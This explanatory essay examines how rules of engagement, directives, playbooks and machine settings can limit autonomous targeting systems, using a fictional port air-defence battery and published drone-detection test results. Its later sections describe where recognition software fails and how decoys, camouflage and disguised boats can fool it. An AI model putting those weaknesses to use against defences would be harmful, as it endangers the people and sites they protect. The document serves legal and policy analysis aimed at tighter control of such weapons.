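# Matching Rules of Engagement to What Autonomous Targeting Systems Can and Cannot Do

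## What rules of engagement do and what an autonomous targeting system changes

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that tell armed forces when, where and how they may use force, and whose permission they need first. NATO's definition, quoted in the announcement of the Asser Institute's *DILEMA-ELSA Lab Workshop on Rules of Engagement for Military AI* (2024), describes them as directives to military forces, including individuals, that set the "circumstances, conditions, degree, and manner" in which they may apply force or take "actions which might be construed as provocative". This covers more than shooting. For example, ROE may regulate pointing a fire-control radar at an aircraft, because that can look like the start of an attack.

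An autonomous targeting system consists of sensors, software and, in some cases, a weapon. It finds and classifies targets and may engage them without a further human decision. Its reliability depends on the weather, jamming, enemy deception and the software version, so people who write rules for it cannot assume that its performance will stay constant.

Governments classify most real ROE, including the core of the American standing rules. Much public discussion therefore relies on the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a training handbook that officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States wrote for an institute in Sanremo, Italy. It offers a menu of rules with blanks for the drafter to fill in. The institute's president, Maurizio Moreno, wrote in the foreword that ROE are often "a mix of military and political policy requirements"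 that must stay within international and domestic law. The political requirements can be quite specific. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the Operational Law Handbook for US military lawyers, lists influencing world opinion and keeping a confrontation from escalating among the reasons for forbidding a weapon.

### Who issues the rules, and how permission travels

ROE are approved by national authorities or by the governing body of an organisation such as the United Nations, with its members' agreement. Under the 2005 American standing rules, the Secretary of Defense approves ROE and may add rules for a particular theatre or mission. Lower commanders may also add rules, but according to the Operational Law Handbook they must notify the Secretary if they tighten rules that he approved.

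Accounts differ on who drafts ROE. Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), says that military legal advisers usually write and manage them. Cole and colleagues assign the drafting to operations or planning staff, with the lawyer as their principal assistant. That arrangement has an advantage for an autonomous system because operations staff work closer to the people who know what the sensors can do, but neither group will necessarily have read the test reports.

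A commander who needs a new rule sends a request to a higher authority, which replies with an authorisation, and an implementation message then puts the rule into force. An authority may also issue a retained rule, which has no effect until a named commander activates it, perhaps for a single case or for a set period or area. Lower-level commanders may restrict the rules they receive, but they may not authorise their forces to exceed them.

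Armed forces differ in how they treat actions that their ROE do not mention. Cole and colleagues draft restrictively, so a commander has no authority for an unmentioned action beyond self-defence. American practice is nearly the opposite. Certain weapons and tactics need specific permission from the Secretary or a senior regional commander, but commanders may generally use any others they have until someone adds a restriction. Two allies could therefore field the same gun under ROE that never mention its automatic-fire mode, and only the crew following the American approach would have permission to switch that mode on, unless some other order forbade it.

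The full text of the ROE sits in an annex to the operation order or in a separate message. Soldiers often get a simplified version on a pocket card, and good units rehearse it in scenarios. Air-defence crews also work under orders that apply to the whole theatre. The U.S. Army's field manual on air and missile defence (2020) makes one officer, the area air defence commander, responsible for a theatre's air-defence ROE. Air-defence plans and orders can also name the posts that hold engagement authority, which is the power to order or permit fire at a target. When an air battle intensifies, a commander may delegate that authority as far down as the leader of an Avenger team, the crew of a vehicle-mounted short-range missile launcher, but the commander remains responsible.

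### Three legal duties

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, sets the outer limit of all ROE. Three of its duties bear most directly on targeting. Distinction requires forces to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian death, injury and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of precautions requires constant care to spare civilians, including by choosing weapons and methods that reduce harm and by giving a warning where circumstances permit.

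A fictional battery guards a working port against attack drones. Its crew must establish that the object on the screen is a drone and not a light aircraft (distinction). If a ferry is in the channel, they must weigh where the wreckage and their own stray rounds will fall (proportionality). If waiting four seconds would bring the drone down over open water, they should ask whether they can safely wait that long (precautions).

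The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that these duties call for human judgement about the particular situation. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, it argues that whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The commander therefore has to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, and allow for changes that a reasonable person would foresee. The ICRC concludes that nobody can do this without strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. It wants a new treaty to impose them, but a commander can write many such limits into orders today.

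ROE may be stricter than the law, because a government is free to use less force than the law allows, but never looser, because no minister or general can suspend the law by order. Cole and colleagues give examples of stricter rules: a commander may prohibit any attack that would foreseeably cause collateral damage, or direct that a target be disabled rather than destroyed. At the port, a government might forbid automatic fire whenever a passenger ship is moving, even when firing would be lawful despite the risk.

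### Self-defence and planned attacks

A unit acting in self-defence responds to conduct, either a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, which means the threat of an imminent attack. American unit commanders always keep the right and the obligation to defend their units, whatever limits are placed on the mission, but they may restrict how individual members of the unit defend themselves. Some other nations recognise only a right, or let higher headquarters limit it. The U.S. Air Force treats self-defence as inherent in all ROE and weapon control procedures, but warns that it may or may not extend to defending others.

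Attacks on planned targets are based on what the target is. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US units may engage it without waiting for it to act. The Operational Law Handbook describes this as a shift in the basis for engagement "from conduct to status". A deliberate attack then goes through a series of checks, which the model list by Cole and colleagues sets out in eleven steps, from authority under the ROE through no-strike lists and expected civilian harm to permission to attack. Even after permission is given, the attacker must reassess if circumstances change.

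Air defence does not fit neatly into either category. If a drone dives at the battery itself, shooting it down is clearly unit self-defence. If the drone is heading for the cranes on the far quay, the crew may be acting to accomplish their mission or to protect others, and they need authority under the ROE to do so. US military lawyers concede that the line is not always clear.

Cole and colleagues list signs of hostile intent, including an attack profile, an approach to within weapon range and a failure to answer a query, but they warn that no checklist of such signs is conclusive. An autonomous weapon fires when its sensor data match a target profile, which is a stored checklist of features such as the shape, speed, heading or heat of a type of target. A rule that allowed automatic fire in self-defence would therefore rely on a checklist where the ROE expect an officer's judgement.

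### From detection to fire

The U.S. Army divides an air-defence engagement into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess the result. Detection means only that a sensor has picked up an object of possible military interest. Tracking records its successive positions. Classification establishes what kind of object it is, down to model and nationality where possible, and discrimination separates real objects of interest from decoys and clutter. Identification determines whether the object is friendly or hostile. The system or its crew then works out what the object threatens and when it will arrive, and assigns a weapon to it.

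Classification and identification are easy to confuse, and the difference matters for the rules. Software at the port could correctly classify an object as a small quadcopter without identifying whose it is, and it could belong to the harbour police.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query to which a friendly aircraft sends a coded reply. A valid reply can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one does not prove that it is hostile, because it may have a broken transponder or the wrong codes, or it may be a civilian aircraft that never carried military codes. In November 2001, a Pentagon council told the services to strengthen their IFF procedures for Mode 4, the encrypted military mode of the time. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) was the result.

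Positive identification is the degree of certainty ROE require that a target is lawful before it is attacked. The term does not specify how a crew should reach that certainty, so Cole and colleagues require the drafter to do so. A rule may require visual identification, with binoculars allowed, or a stated number or combination of means from a list of thirteen, including IFF, thermal imaging, data-link information and the origin and behaviour of the track. A further rule can ban information from a named source. Positive identification may therefore require an officer to identify the target through binoculars in one operation and two sensors to agree in another.

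In air defence, a standing order called the weapons control status sets how sure a unit must be of a target's identity before it fires. Under "weapons free" a unit may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. "Weapons free" is the most dangerous setting for a friendly pilot whose transponder has failed, because a missing IFF reply is enough to let the crew fire.

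### Recommending, asking and firing

Autonomous targeting systems differ in what happens between identification and fire:

- Some only recommend. The software labels a track hostile, and a person decides what to do about it.
- Some fire after approval. The system has selected the target and prepared the shot, and it waits for an operator's consent.
- Some fire unless stopped. Once a person has switched the system on, it engages whatever fits its target profile while an operator watches and can cancel.

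The ICRC defines an "autonomous weapon system" as a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention after activation. This includes close-in guns on ships and active protection systems on vehicles, which usually have a human supervisor, as well as mines, which have none. The definition excludes tools that only advise, but rules of engagement have to cover those too, because a wrong "hostile" label can lead to a wrongful attack whether the system is supervised, unsupervised or only advisory.

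Vestner, in his Lieber Institute article, uses the related terms direct, shared and supervisory control and proposes that ROE state which form applies in which situation. This is sensible because one gun may offer several modes, and a rule that names only the gun leaves open which mode may be used. The modes can also differ less in practice than their definitions suggest. An operator who has three seconds to approve a shot and sees only the software's label contributes little more to the decision than one who can only cancel the shot. The Asser Institute organisers expect automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it, to set in under this kind of operational pressure.

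In the past, militaries limited the risk by other means. They have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with a human supervisor, and many of the weapons are fixed in place. The ICRC reports that these constraints are loosening. A working port never met the condition that civilians be absent, because ferries, helicopters and hobby drones operate there.

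### A fixed rule and a moving performance

Suppose the port battery's ROE permit fire "only on positively identified targets", and define positive identification as agreement between the track's behaviour on radar and the camera software's classification. On the clear days when the developers tested the system, that agreement was good evidence. If fog comes in or the enemy starts jamming the radar, the radar and camera software may still return answers, and the display may still show "hostile". Within a few minutes, a crew following the rule to the letter would be firing on much weaker evidence than the rule's author had in mind.

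It can also happen slowly. Three weeks later the manufacturer updates the software to catch a new type of drone, and the new version also labels some light aircraft hostile. Testing would have to establish how often it does so. The wording of the ROE hasn't changed, but they now permit something different. The mismatch can also make the rules too strict. A rule that bans automatic fire because the old camera was poor may stay in force after the camera is replaced, and drones will get through that the battery could safely have stopped.

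Human lookouts also see badly in fog, and ROE have always had to allow for that. But a lookout generally knows when he cannot see and can say so, while a classifier may keep issuing labels with no outward sign of trouble. Every battery that runs the same version may also make the same mistake at the same time.

ROE are appealing here partly because they are brief. The Asser Institute organisers argue that many commanders and operators will get more from a short, clear instruction than from a technical readout, and that an authority could use ROE to bar a system from conditions where it has not been tested. Whether such a bar belongs in the ROE or in a lower order is debated. In either case, it works only if someone at the battery can tell that conditions are outside the tested range.

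Vestner puts more weight on flexibility. ROE usually state who may change which limits at which level of command, and he thinks this is useful for systems that learn from new inputs. The ICRC is much less comfortable with such systems, because a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning changes how it functions after activation so that its user can no longer predict its effects. Changing the ROE would not fix that. Even with software that stays fixed between updates, flexibility helps only when a person notices the change and asks for a new rule. Cole and colleagues call for continual reassessment as the mission develops, the intelligence picture changes, or the enemy adopts new tactics, but their 2009 text does not list changes in the force's own sensors or software.

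## Choosing the document that carries each rule

A drafter who wants to limit an autonomous targeting system must first decide where to write the limit. "No automatic fire while a ferry is in the channel" could be a line in the port battery's ROE, a paragraph in an order from the force commander, a step in the crew's written procedures, or a setting in the software. The wording might be nearly the same in all four, but the choice determines who can change the limit later, how long the change takes, and whether the person at the console reads it.

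### Four places for a limit

A tactical directive is an order that regulates one type of mission, unit or weapon within an operation. Forces issue it alongside the ROE, often with a targeting directive, which restricts the objects they may attack and sets out how to limit civilian harm. A playbook is a set of instructions for one mission that covers what the operators and the machine do in each foreseen situation. Machine settings are values stored in the system, such as the edges of a no-fire sector.

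The table compares typical arrangements. The speeds are rough estimates, and forces differ.

| | Who can change it | How fast | Who reads it | Technical detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROE | The government or alliance body that approved them; lower commanders may only tighten them | Days to months, or at once if a retained rule covers the case | Commanders, operations staff, lawyers; crews usually get a card | Low: zones, named weapons, permitted modes |
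| Tactical or targeting directive | The force commander, within the ROE | Hours to days | Unit commanders and their staffs | Medium: software versions, weather limits, required sensors |
| Playbook | The unit commander, within the ROE and directives | Hours | The crew, who rehearse it | High: individual steps at the console |
| Machine settings | The crew for some, technical staff or the manufacturer for others | Seconds for a switch, weeks or more for new software | Possibly nobody, unless the display shows them | Exact values, but only for things the system can measure |

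The top document can be slow to change. In 2020, for example, the Operational Law Handbook still listed the American standing rules of 2005 as current. Rules for a single mission change faster. Slow change can also be useful, because a limit that a government puts in the ROE stays until the government lifts it, even if the battery commander finds it inconvenient.

Few people at the console will have read the full ROE. Combat pilots normally carry a summary in their "special instructions", according to *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (Boddens Hosang, 2021), a chapter the Dutch defence ministry's deputy director of legal affairs wrote in a personal capacity. An air-defence crew that has to switch between firing modes could carry a similar summary.

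Boddens Hosang also gives the example of a tactical directive that forbids artillery to fire unless a forward observer can see the target. The law does not require this if the gunners take proper care, but a force may want it for political reasons. Some collections of model ROE, including the handbook by Cole and colleagues, contain rules for the same purpose, so whether such a rule belongs in the ROE or in a tactical directive is partly a matter of national habit. Neither document covers how the observer contacts the guns or how the crew aims them.

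That omission is harmless for a howitzer, because the operating instructions do not select the target. An autonomous system's instructions partly do, because what the gun shoots at can depend on whether the operator chooses automatic mode and how closely an object must match the profile before the software classifies it as a drone. A drafter who leaves all of this to the operating manual also leaves part of the targeting decision to it.

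Much of it belongs in the playbook. Armed forces already have close equivalents in their standard operating procedures and their "tactics, techniques and procedures". Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, count these among the institutional tools that shape military technology below the level of treaties and national law. Units can write them quickly. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, offers five draft procedures for AI targeting because formal doctrine does not yet include any. But a playbook written by one battery binds only that battery, and a new commander can rewrite it.

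Machine settings have the longest record of carrying rules for autonomous weapons. Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, describes this history in the Center for a New American Security's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). American autonomous weapons compare what they detect with a library of approved targets and attack only what matches. Designers also limit where and for how long the weapons search. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine fielded in 1979, listened only for submarines and ignored surface ships.

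Such limits did not always satisfy the Pentagon. LOCAAS, a loitering weapon meant to hunt missile launchers, could search a 62-square-mile area for anything that matched its target library. It did well in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Pentagon leaders worried that the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially over larger areas and longer missions.

A drafter can use only the settings the manufacturer has built. Persi Paoli and Afina point out that defence contracts can impose requirements on a system's design. If the port battery's buyers never asked for an adjustable no-fire sector, the limit has to go in the playbook, and the crew has to remember it.

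### How much the ROE should carry

Tobias Vestner would put a good deal in the ROE. In his Lieber Institute article of 2024, he calls them holistic, because they already combine political, military and legal considerations and have room for ethical ones, such as how much error is acceptable. They can be specific to one use of a technology, which matters because an autonomous weapon and a program that manages health care need different limits. He also considers them both concrete and flexible, since staff can write them for a single mission and change them as it develops. By his account, ROE can specify:

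- the zone or the list of tasks for which operators may use the system;
- the form of human control in each situation, and how to exercise it;
- time checks, and pre-set instructions to engage or not engage particular targets;
- the unexpected events that the system should flag, and when the operator must report them to a superior;
- the decisions that a commander or operator must refer upward;
- when a commander must seek legal advice;
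- whether an algorithm that has developed new features needs a new legal review.

Most of these items are instructions for people, but a few could be programmed directly into the system. Vestner's earlier working paper, *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes ROE as a possible framework to program into a system, which would then take no action outside its authorised zone or tasks. It also warns that if AI makes it possible to use a wider range of more detailed and faster-changing ROE, staff may struggle to keep track of who or what may use force, and under which conditions.

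That is a reason to keep ROE short. Vestner's proposal allows for this, since he expects ROE to refer readers to manuals and directives for guidance on how to exercise control.

The Asser Institute tested the idea by attempting a draft at a two-day workshop in November 2024. *Rules of engagement for military artificial intelligence* (2024), the institute's announcement, describes how fifteen military personnel, technical specialists and researchers, led by Berenice Boutin and Jonathan Kwik, worked on a fictional use case. They considered whether traditional numbered ROE could carry instructions specific to AI, and how the authorities who issue military directives would turn complex technical matters into clear guidance for the forces.

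The resulting policy brief, *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports agreement that ROE remain foundational, but that AI's complexity and unpredictability may require flexible directives written for a particular context. It recommends prioritizing these AI-specific directives, which drafters would build by choosing among existing types of military document. The institute's summary, *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* (2025), adds that effective control needs thorough risk assessments, clear instructions and continuing training for operators.

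This is the opinion of a small group that spent two days on an invented case. It helps show what drafters find hard, but it is not evidence that crews make fewer mistakes under a directive than under ROE.

Boddens Hosang takes a position between the two. He thinks the classic ROE concept can cope with autonomous weapons but may eventually need some customisation, with a move "from operator-oriented to weapon-specific ROE". At the port, an operator-oriented rule would permit the crew to engage hostile drones, while a weapon-specific rule would permit this gun, in automatic mode, to engage small uncrewed aircraft in the seaward sector.

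A weapon-specific rule is attractive because once a gun selects its own targets, nobody is deciding at that moment whether the rule for operators applies. Boddens Hosang notes that once an automatic defence fires, its supervisor can intervene only by shutting it down to prevent more firing, and he distinguishes this oversight from actual control. But a weapon-specific rule goes out of date when the weapon is updated, and if the rule is in the ROE, someone then has to ask the national government to amend it.

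*Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in The American Mind, argues that the weapons control statuses (free, tight and hold) extend naturally to autonomous systems. The statuses give a crew a familiar starting point, but "weapons tight" doesn't specify how confident a classifier must be before its label counts as positive identification.

Allies may set that number differently. *AI on the Frontline*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that NATO members are deploying AI systems with different confidence thresholds and operational rules, so allies may read the same data differently. If a second country sent a battery to the port and the thresholds appeared only in each system's settings, one crew could fire at an object that the other was still trying to identify. A joint directive would at least make the difference visible. The two numbers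 might not be comparable, though, because different classifiers can produce very different scores for equally good evidence.

Work's seven principles, proposed to the Pentagon in the CNAS paper, spread the limits over several documents. The chain of command must set out objectives, methods, ROE, special instructions and "expressed limitations". Only humans may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill, and they cannot transfer responsibility for that decision to a machine. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon needs enough information about its performance, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon may then complete the sequence within authorised legal, ethical, operational, spatial and time limits, with real-time supervision optional. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is behaving unexpectedly, and any unintended engagement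 against non-combatants requires an investigation.

Work argues against requiring a human at every step, using the example of a bomb that releases 40 submunitions over a group of vehicles. They strike within seconds, and supervising each would take 40 operators. The argument is strong for that bomb, because a person has just chosen the group of targets and little can change before impact. It is weaker for a battery that stays in automatic mode all night while ships and helicopters come and go. The bounds matter more when people supervise fewer individual shots, but Work does not specify which document should hold each one. He also wrote his principles to build on a 2012 Pentagon directive that the department replaced in January 2023 (CNAS, 2023).

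These authors all want to keep ROE and disagree mostly about how much technical detail belongs in them. A practical way to settle this for any one limit is to ask who should be able to loosen it. If the answer is a minister, the limit belongs in the ROE. If it is the force commander acting on new test results, a directive is better. If it is the battery commander, the limit can go in the playbook. A crew member should be able to loosen a setting alone only if a mistake would do little harm. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, proposes that only Congress be able to change one limit, the minimum human involvement in lethal decisions.

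### What software can hold

In his 2021 paper, Vestner expects traditional orders to become largely irrelevant for controlling AI systems. Their function would pass to the people who develop a system, program its mission parameters and give it inputs during an operation. A technician who widens a gun's engagement sector by ten degrees would then in effect be issuing an order, perhaps without the authority to do so. Whoever approves the directive should therefore also approve the values set in the system, and someone should keep a human-readable record of them.

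Zones, times and target classes are the easiest limits to encode, because a system can compare them with a position, a clock and a classifier's output. An encoded limit still applies when the crew is tired. But it depends on accurate measurement, so "Do not engage helicopters" works only if the software recognises helicopters.

A hard lock can also stop a crew from doing something its ROE permit. If a drone dives at the battery from inside a locked sector, an American commander is obligated to defend the unit, but the gun will not fire. The drafter has to decide whether the crew can override the lock and who may order an override.

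In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers try to encode the legal tests themselves. They follow a commander's targeting process through six steps: analysing the goal, analysing targets, comparing weapons, assigning them, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. They attach legal tests to these steps and write three of the tests as formulas. Each formula uses a possible attack's expected incidental harm to civilians (IH) and its military advantage (MA).

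- Choice of target: if two targets offer a similar MA, attack the one with the lower IH.
- Proportionality: an attack is legal if IH ÷ MA is no greater than a threshold, p.
- Minimising harm: among the available options, choose the one with the lowest IH ÷ MA.

The formulas show which information the tests share and where the difficulty lies. The law forbids "excessive" harm but gives no value for p, and there is no common unit for comparing injured ferry passengers with undamaged cranes. Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that both quantities are hard to quantify. They describe their aim as exploratory and do not claim that anyone could build such a system in practice.

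Even with agreed numbers, a formula can depart from the rule it is meant to express. Suppose staff at the port score two options on an arbitrary scale. Firing at once has an expected harm of 2 and an advantage of 10, for a ratio of 0.2. Waiting for the drone to cross open water halves the harm to 1, but the port might lose a crane during the delay, so the advantage falls to 4 and the ratio rises to 0.25. The formula selects firing at once, with twice the expected harm. That may be right, since the law requires only feasible precautions and lets a commander weigh the risks of waiting. But the formula replaces the commander's judgement about whether waiting is feasible here.

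A smaller problem is that the formula for choosing a target, as printed, selects the second target whenever the formula's condition is not met. This includes cases where the two advantages differ, which the treaty article does not cover.

Hostile intent is hard to encode for a similar reason. Software can store the usual signs and alert the crew when several appear together, but a pilot with an engine failure and a dead radio could set off the same alert.

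Context complicates the simpler limits too. Kwik and colleagues observe that a weapon that is poor at telling military from civilian objects is not necessarily indiscriminate if it is meant for use underwater. Kwik (2026) makes the same point about a desert in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a Brussels presentation. He adds that many of the people who develop and buy these systems lack legal training and find it hard to turn abstract principles into specifications. He proposes a toolkit that lists the legally relevant factors, ways to evaluate them, and which combinations are dangerous. He planned to release it openly in the last quarter of 2026.

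A factory setting cannot determine whether a system is lawful to use in a particular place. The same target library might be acceptable ten miles out to sea and reckless beside a passenger terminal, so someone who knows the port has to write that restriction.

### Six rules for the port battery

The allocation below applies these considerations to the fictional battery. Its figures are invented, and a different government could reasonably put some of the rules in different documents.

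1. "The battery may engage drones that are attacking the port, and may use automatic mode to do so." This goes in the ROE. Protecting the cranes may go beyond the crew's own self-defence, so the permission has to come from an authority that can grant it. Naming the mode also avoids the problem of allies who interpret silence in opposite ways.

2. "No automatic fire while a passenger ship is moving in the channel." This also belongs in the ROE, because the government has chosen to be stricter than the law and should be the one to relax the limit. The playbook then explains how the crew learns that a ferry has sailed, for instance by a call from the harbour master. A software lock alone would be a poor choice, since the battery's sensors might miss a ferry behind a warehouse.

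3. "Automatic mode only in visibility above three kilometres, and only with the software version named here." A tactical directive suits this rule. Both values come from testing and will change more often than a minister should have to sign something. They are also too important for the battery commander to alter during a busy week.

4. "The gun does not fire into the sector above the passenger terminal." The machine should enforce this, because a bearing is easy to measure and a crew under attack may forget it. The targeting directive holds the official bearings, and the crew compares them with the stored values at the start of each watch. If the two differ, the directive prevails and the gun stays out of automatic mode until someone corrects the setting. The same directive names the officer who may unlock the sector in self-defence.

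5. "Before approving a shot at a small, slow quadcopter, ask the harbour police whether they are flying one." This is a playbook step. It depends on a local radio channel and on what the police happen to own, and the crew should be able to revise it the same afternoon if either changes. The playbook also has to give a time limit for the reply, or the drone may arrive first. In automatic mode nobody would make the call, so the battery also needs a setting that excludes small, slow quadcopters from automatic fire.

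6. "An aircraft that shows hostile intent may be engaged." The ROE carry this permission, and the authority to apply it stays with a named officer. The playbook can list the warning signs and the software can highlight them on the display, but no setting should turn a number of matching signs into permission to fire. A light aircraft in trouble, low over the harbour and silent on the radio, could match most of the list.

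## Turning test results into limits on use

The reliability of a directive that allows automatic mode "only in visibility above three kilometres" depends on the testing behind that figure. Drafters rarely run the tests themselves, so their job is to ask the engineers for the right figures, read them with some scepticism, and turn them into conditions that a crew can observe.

Lawyers on both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons need those figures. The ICRC argues that activating a weapon without knowing which other objects could set it off is an indiscriminate attack. It also expects users to understand the sensors, the target profile, the effects of weather and how the enemy might deceive the weapon. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, is much more favorable to these weapons. It argues that a weapon does not break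 the law merely because it could hit a civilian object. For example, an anti-tank weapon might engage heavy construction vehicles by mistake, but using it near them could still be lawful if no more discriminate weapon were available and the risk to civilians did not outweigh the military advantage. This argument relies on such mistakes being "fairly predictable", and predicting them requires testing the weapon against construction vehicles.

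### What to ask the engineers for

The detection rate is the share of hostile objects that the system classifies as hostile. The false alarm rate is the share of non-hostile objects that it classifies as hostile. If the system needs less evidence to classify an object as a drone, it will detect more drones but also mistake more gulls for drones. Either rate therefore means little unless engineers report both at the same setting.

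*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) reports a trade-off between missed drones and false detections in software that detects drones in thermal images. One detector missed 54% of the drones, and 3% of its detections were wrong. A smaller version missed 42%, but 37% of its detections were wrong.

Engineers also count false alarms in different ways. Lenhard and colleagues report the share of detections that are wrong, which depends partly on how many drones there were to find. Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026), in *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation*, detect drones by sound and set their detector to raise a false alarm in 1% of drone-free one-second stretches of recording. That comes to about 36 false alarms an hour if every one reaches the operator, though they expect practical systems to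 merge or filter detections first. A drafter should check what each percentage is a share of and insist on rates per tracked object, because the crew decides object by object whether to shoot.

The rates also have to come separately for each condition. Lenhard and colleagues broke down their larger detector's results by background:

| Background | Share of drones the detector missed, per image | Share of its detections that were wrong |
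|---|---|---|
| Water | 12% | 1% |
| Sky | 22% | 3% |
| Mountains | 51% | 2% |
| Jungle | 58% | 1% |
| Buildings | 64% | 11% |
| Urban areas | 68% | 2% |

A port has water on one side and buildings on the other, so the average of 54% does not describe performance on either side. More training images would not necessarily help, since 43% of the training images already showed scenes with buildings.

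These are small research models trained on public images, and a military system with better sensors might do much better. The figures also measure detection in single images, and *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025) points out that software can often infer a missed drone from the neighbouring images. If misses were independent, a detector with a 68% miss rate would overlook a drone in all 25 images of one second of video only about once in 15,000 tries. Lenhard and colleagues found, however, that misses were concentrated where drones passed in front of vegetation or structures, so a drone could spend most of its approach where the detector is likely to miss it. The most useful figure is the share of approaching drones that the system detects in time to act.

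Testers should also report results separately for each type of object. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) grouped cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single "vehicle" class so that it could evaluate models trained on civilian images. That was reasonable for its purpose, but a perfect score on that class would not show that the software can tell a bus from a tank.

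The drafter then needs a written record of the targets, surroundings, weather and interference present when the engineers measured performance. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a collection of radar images of 40 vehicle types, is a good model. It records that most flights took place between eight in the evening and two in the morning, in light wind and without rain. To explain why this matters, it notes that recognition software had reached nearly 99% accuracy on the basic settings of a 1990s collection, but in conditions so favourable that the score does not show the problem is solved.

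A good test report also lists the conditions that were not tested. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) evaluates a radar recognition model on twelve benchmarks, but states that its robustness tests centred on one kind of grainy noise and do not establish how the model performs with a different sensor, resolution or date. Where engineers can vary a condition, they should report performance as a curve instead of a single figure. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) looks for systematic errors by corrupting test images in steps from 20% to 80% severity. The port's engineers could do the same with simulated fog to learn whether performance declines gradually or drops suddenly.

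Finally, the drafter should ask what the crew sees when the system fails. In one sequence that Lenhard and colleagues describe, the camera's contrast shifted abruptly, probably because of its automatic adjustment, and the software lost a drone that was still visible in the images. The box around the drone disappeared, which on a console would look the same as the drone flying away.

### How recognition goes wrong

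Recognition software learns whatever patterns separate the objects in its training data, including patterns that come from the background or the camera. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) call the result brittleness, meaning that performance drops quickly outside the training data, sometimes because of differences a person would consider irrelevant. They give the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also warn that repeatedly tuning a system against one test site can fit it to that site, so that it does worse even in places its training data covered.

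Even a change of camera can make a detector much less accurate. Lenhard and colleagues tested drone detectors on recordings of the same flights from two thermal cameras, scoring them from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines hits and false detections. On the second camera's images, a detector trained on that camera scored 0.69, and one trained on the first camera scored 0.46. On the first camera's images, it made almost no difference which camera a detector was trained on, and this would have been hard to predict. In the worst case, a detector trained on greyscale images taken from the ground missed practically every drone in a set of false-colour images taken from the air.

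Sound detectors have the same weakness. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms, Reuter and colleagues detected about 92% of drone sounds in familiar conditions, 82.5% on average in unfamiliar ones, and 66% in the hardest set. Distance mattered even more, with detection falling from 99% within 50 metres to about half between 100 and 150 metres and 3% between 150 and 200 metres.

A targeting system can mistake harmless objects for targets because they can share the few measured features that make up a target profile. The broader the profile, the more harmless objects it covers, as with the Patriot missile system's classification criteria in 2003. The detector in *UAV-DETR* (2026) sometimes mistook birds for drones, mostly when a bird had a very similar shape and flew close to a real drone. Lenhard and colleagues' detector made the same mistake with aircraft. Reuter and colleagues' sound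 detector raised false alarms on about 17% of washing-machine recordings and 16% of chainsaw recordings, presumably because both machines make a steady mechanical hum.

Objects common at a particular site can therefore raise a system's error rate above its average. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a camera system that protects birds of prey around wind turbines. The system mistook only 1.1% of other objects for birds, but the false alarm rate rose significantly when the test included paragliders from a nearby airfield. At the port, kites on the beach or aircraft from a flying club across the bay might have the same effect.

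An enemy can deliberately create look-alikes with decoys, which copy the features in the target profile to attract fire, or hide those features with camouflage. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) assembled images of military vehicles under foliage, netting and special multi-spectral covers. Most were close-ups in which the vehicle remained easy to see, but the covers hid the details that distinguish one type from another. The types included the American M1A2 tank and the Russian T-90, so a system could detect a camouflaged tank and still be wrong about which side it belonged to.

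Disguise also works on the water. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studied uncrewed attack boats approaching a defended site. Printed patterns on the hull hid a boat from the camera software in up to 29% of attempts, but never made the software classify it as benign. Physically disguising the boat as a harmless one could defeat the camera, and checking that radar also detected a boat did not help, because a real boat was there. Behaviour was harder to fake. In simulations built from recorded ship traffic, a check on how fast a supposed pleasure boat was closing on the site flagged 94–95% of direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots within four nautical miles, while a check on speed alone flagged 12%. Ferries and yachts also head straight for ports, so someone drafting rules for a port would need to know the false alarm rate on local traffic before relying on the closing-speed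 check.

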